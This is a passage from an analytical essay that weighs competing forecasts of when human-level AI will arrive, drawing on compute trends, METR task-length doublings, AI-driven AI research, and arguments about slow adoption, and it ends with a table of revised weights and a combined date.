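These results support the people who extended the faster trend, but all come from one short period in which AI did unusually well. A slow eighteen months could make the same forecasters look too optimistic. Most of the questions were also about tests and sales. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now.

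Another exercise suggests that accurate forecasts of test scores are little evidence of accurate timelines. Epoch AI reported on 421 people who had forecast AI results for 2025, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine learning research, but expected only half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

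### Trends in computing and test scores

The simplest present argument is that effective compute has grown fast, ability has grown with it, and a few more years of the same will be enough. This argument succeeds the forecasts of Moravec and Legg, but it has a measured relation between training compute and performance, which they lacked. The supply of chips is still growing quickly. The computing power of shipments from Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips for AI, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

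The argument fails if growth slows too soon, and on this point the old forecasts are a misleading comparison. Moravec relied on computers getting cheaper, which they had done for most of a century. Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from higher spending, which cannot keep rising so fast for long. The 10.7-fold figure implies that spending rises about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $40 billion in five years and over $3 trillion in ten. If spending stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and progress would be a little under two-thirds as fast. Progress might slow further, since some better methods help only on larger computers.

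Forecasters also don't agree on how much compute AI needs to reach human level. Moravec and Cotra based their estimates on the brain, while present forecasters often judge by how far AI seems to have come. The present approach may well be better, because AI is now close enough to human level for people to compare it with human workers directly. But the estimate then depends on who is judging. Someone impressed by the models' work on open problems in mathematics will think human-level AI is closer than someone who has watched the same models fail at office work.

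### METR's task lengths

METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. If that length keeps doubling, it will eventually reach the length of a real project. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, has used this trend to predict when there will be an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the task length he thought necessary from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

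By a rough calculation, the growth rate matters more than the target, as with Cotra's report. Going from three hours, which AI reached in April 2026, to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.4 doublings, or 3.1 years at four months each and 4.3 years at 5.5 months. Requiring three years of work instead of one adds only about six months at the faster rate. Even the faster rate leads to the middle of 2029, so a median of mid-2028 also relies on the doublings speeding up or on other evidence.

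Of the past models, METR's trend most resembles Moravec's, which also counted doublings up to a human standard. METR's is better in one respect, because it measures what AI can do and not the hardware it runs on. Its weakness is that performance on test tasks may not carry over to real work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they also use revenue.

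Naam's comparison of tests with real work shows how much this could matter. The thirtyfold gap at OpenAI is about five doublings, or twenty months at four months per doubling. A constant gap would delay the forecast by those twenty months, but the delay will keep growing if tests keep getting easier relative to real work.

The AI Futures Project has also scored its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts because most others underestimated the pace by more.

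### AI that does AI research

The earliest dates now come from forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecast mainly because METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled. They calculate that the speedup due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

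Others have reached similar views. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year, unless AI development slows. These forecasters read and interview one another, and several rely on the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence, as it was among the futurists of the 1990s.

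The argument comes from Good and Yudkowsky, but it no longer depends on the step that failed for Yudkowsky, in which a weak program improves itself up to human level, because people have already done most of that work. No one has yet proven that each gain makes the next one easier, which would keep progress speeding up after AI takes over the research. A single doubling of pace at one company can't establish this, and Google reported no overall acceleration in October.

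Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this step in particular. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he considers a case where AI improves its own software while the supply of chips and data stays roughly fixed. An explosion would require the gains to continue through many orders of magnitude before fading. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

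Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, and Kokotajlo's 50% is odds of one to one. A likelihood ratio of 2 would raise Erdil's 20% to 33%, and a ratio of ½ would lower Kokotajlo's 50% to 33%. Their disagreement is only a little larger than the uncertainty in the audit. The old forecasts cannot settle it, but measuring how the pace changes over the next few generations of models could.

### Missing abilities and slow adoption

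Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Arguments for such dates usually name something that AI still cannot do or that the economy cannot do quickly. Patel, for example, has argued for the past year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo also accepts that current AI needs far too much data, but he expects this and similar limits to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research.

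Dreyfus and Lanier also named real weaknesses, and AI overcame most of them when methods or scale changed. This is a good reason to doubt that a weakness in current models will last until 2040 just because it exists now. Anyone arguing that it will last needs to explain why neither larger models nor automated research would remove it within a few years. The slow collection of physical data might explain this for robots, but a similar explanation is harder to find for learning on the job.

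Erdil differs from earlier sceptics in two ways. Unlike most of them, he gives dates and probabilities. He also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If neither happens, AI will have progressed more slowly than one of the more cautious forecasters expected.

The other difference is that some present arguments concern adoption rather than ability. Companies have to reorganise their work before AI can replace much of it, and physical industries need new equipment. Slow adoption could therefore delay full automation for a long time without delaying human-level AI at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument for slow adoption, comparing AI with earlier technologies whose effects took decades to spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025),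 they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Hardly any forecast in the audit gave a date for adoption, so the audit is of almost no use in weighing these arguments.

### Revised weights

The table shows the comparisons. Task lengths and the other trends share a single ratio because much of the same evidence supports both, and counting it twice would exaggerate its weight.

| Present argument | Load-bearing step | Past model | Where the resemblance fails | Ratio |
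|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing and test scores | Growth continues until AI reaches human level | Moravec and Legg | The effect of compute is measured, but growth relies on spending | 1½, shared with task lengths |
| Task lengths | Success on long test tasks carries over to real work | Moravec's count of doublings | It measures ability directly | Shared with trends |
| AI doing AI research | Each gain makes the next one easier | Good and Yudkowsky | It starts near human level, with some speed-up already measured | 1½ |
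| Missing abilities and slow adoption | The obstacle outlasts larger models and automated research | Dreyfus and Lanier | Erdil gives dates, and adoption is a separate question | ¾ |

These ratios are closer together than those in the example, because each present argument differs from its predecessor in ways that make the old verdict less relevant. The resulting weights are 40% for trends, 40% for research and 20% for obstacles. With the same three dates, these weights give a combined date of June 2030, about nine months earlier than equal weights do. The uncertainty is at least as large as before.

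If human-level AI has not arrived by December 2027, the argument from AI research will lose some weight, because it gave a higher chance of arrival by then than the other arguments did. The combined date would then move to October 2031. One year without human-level AI would therefore change the date by about fifteen months, more than the whole audit did.
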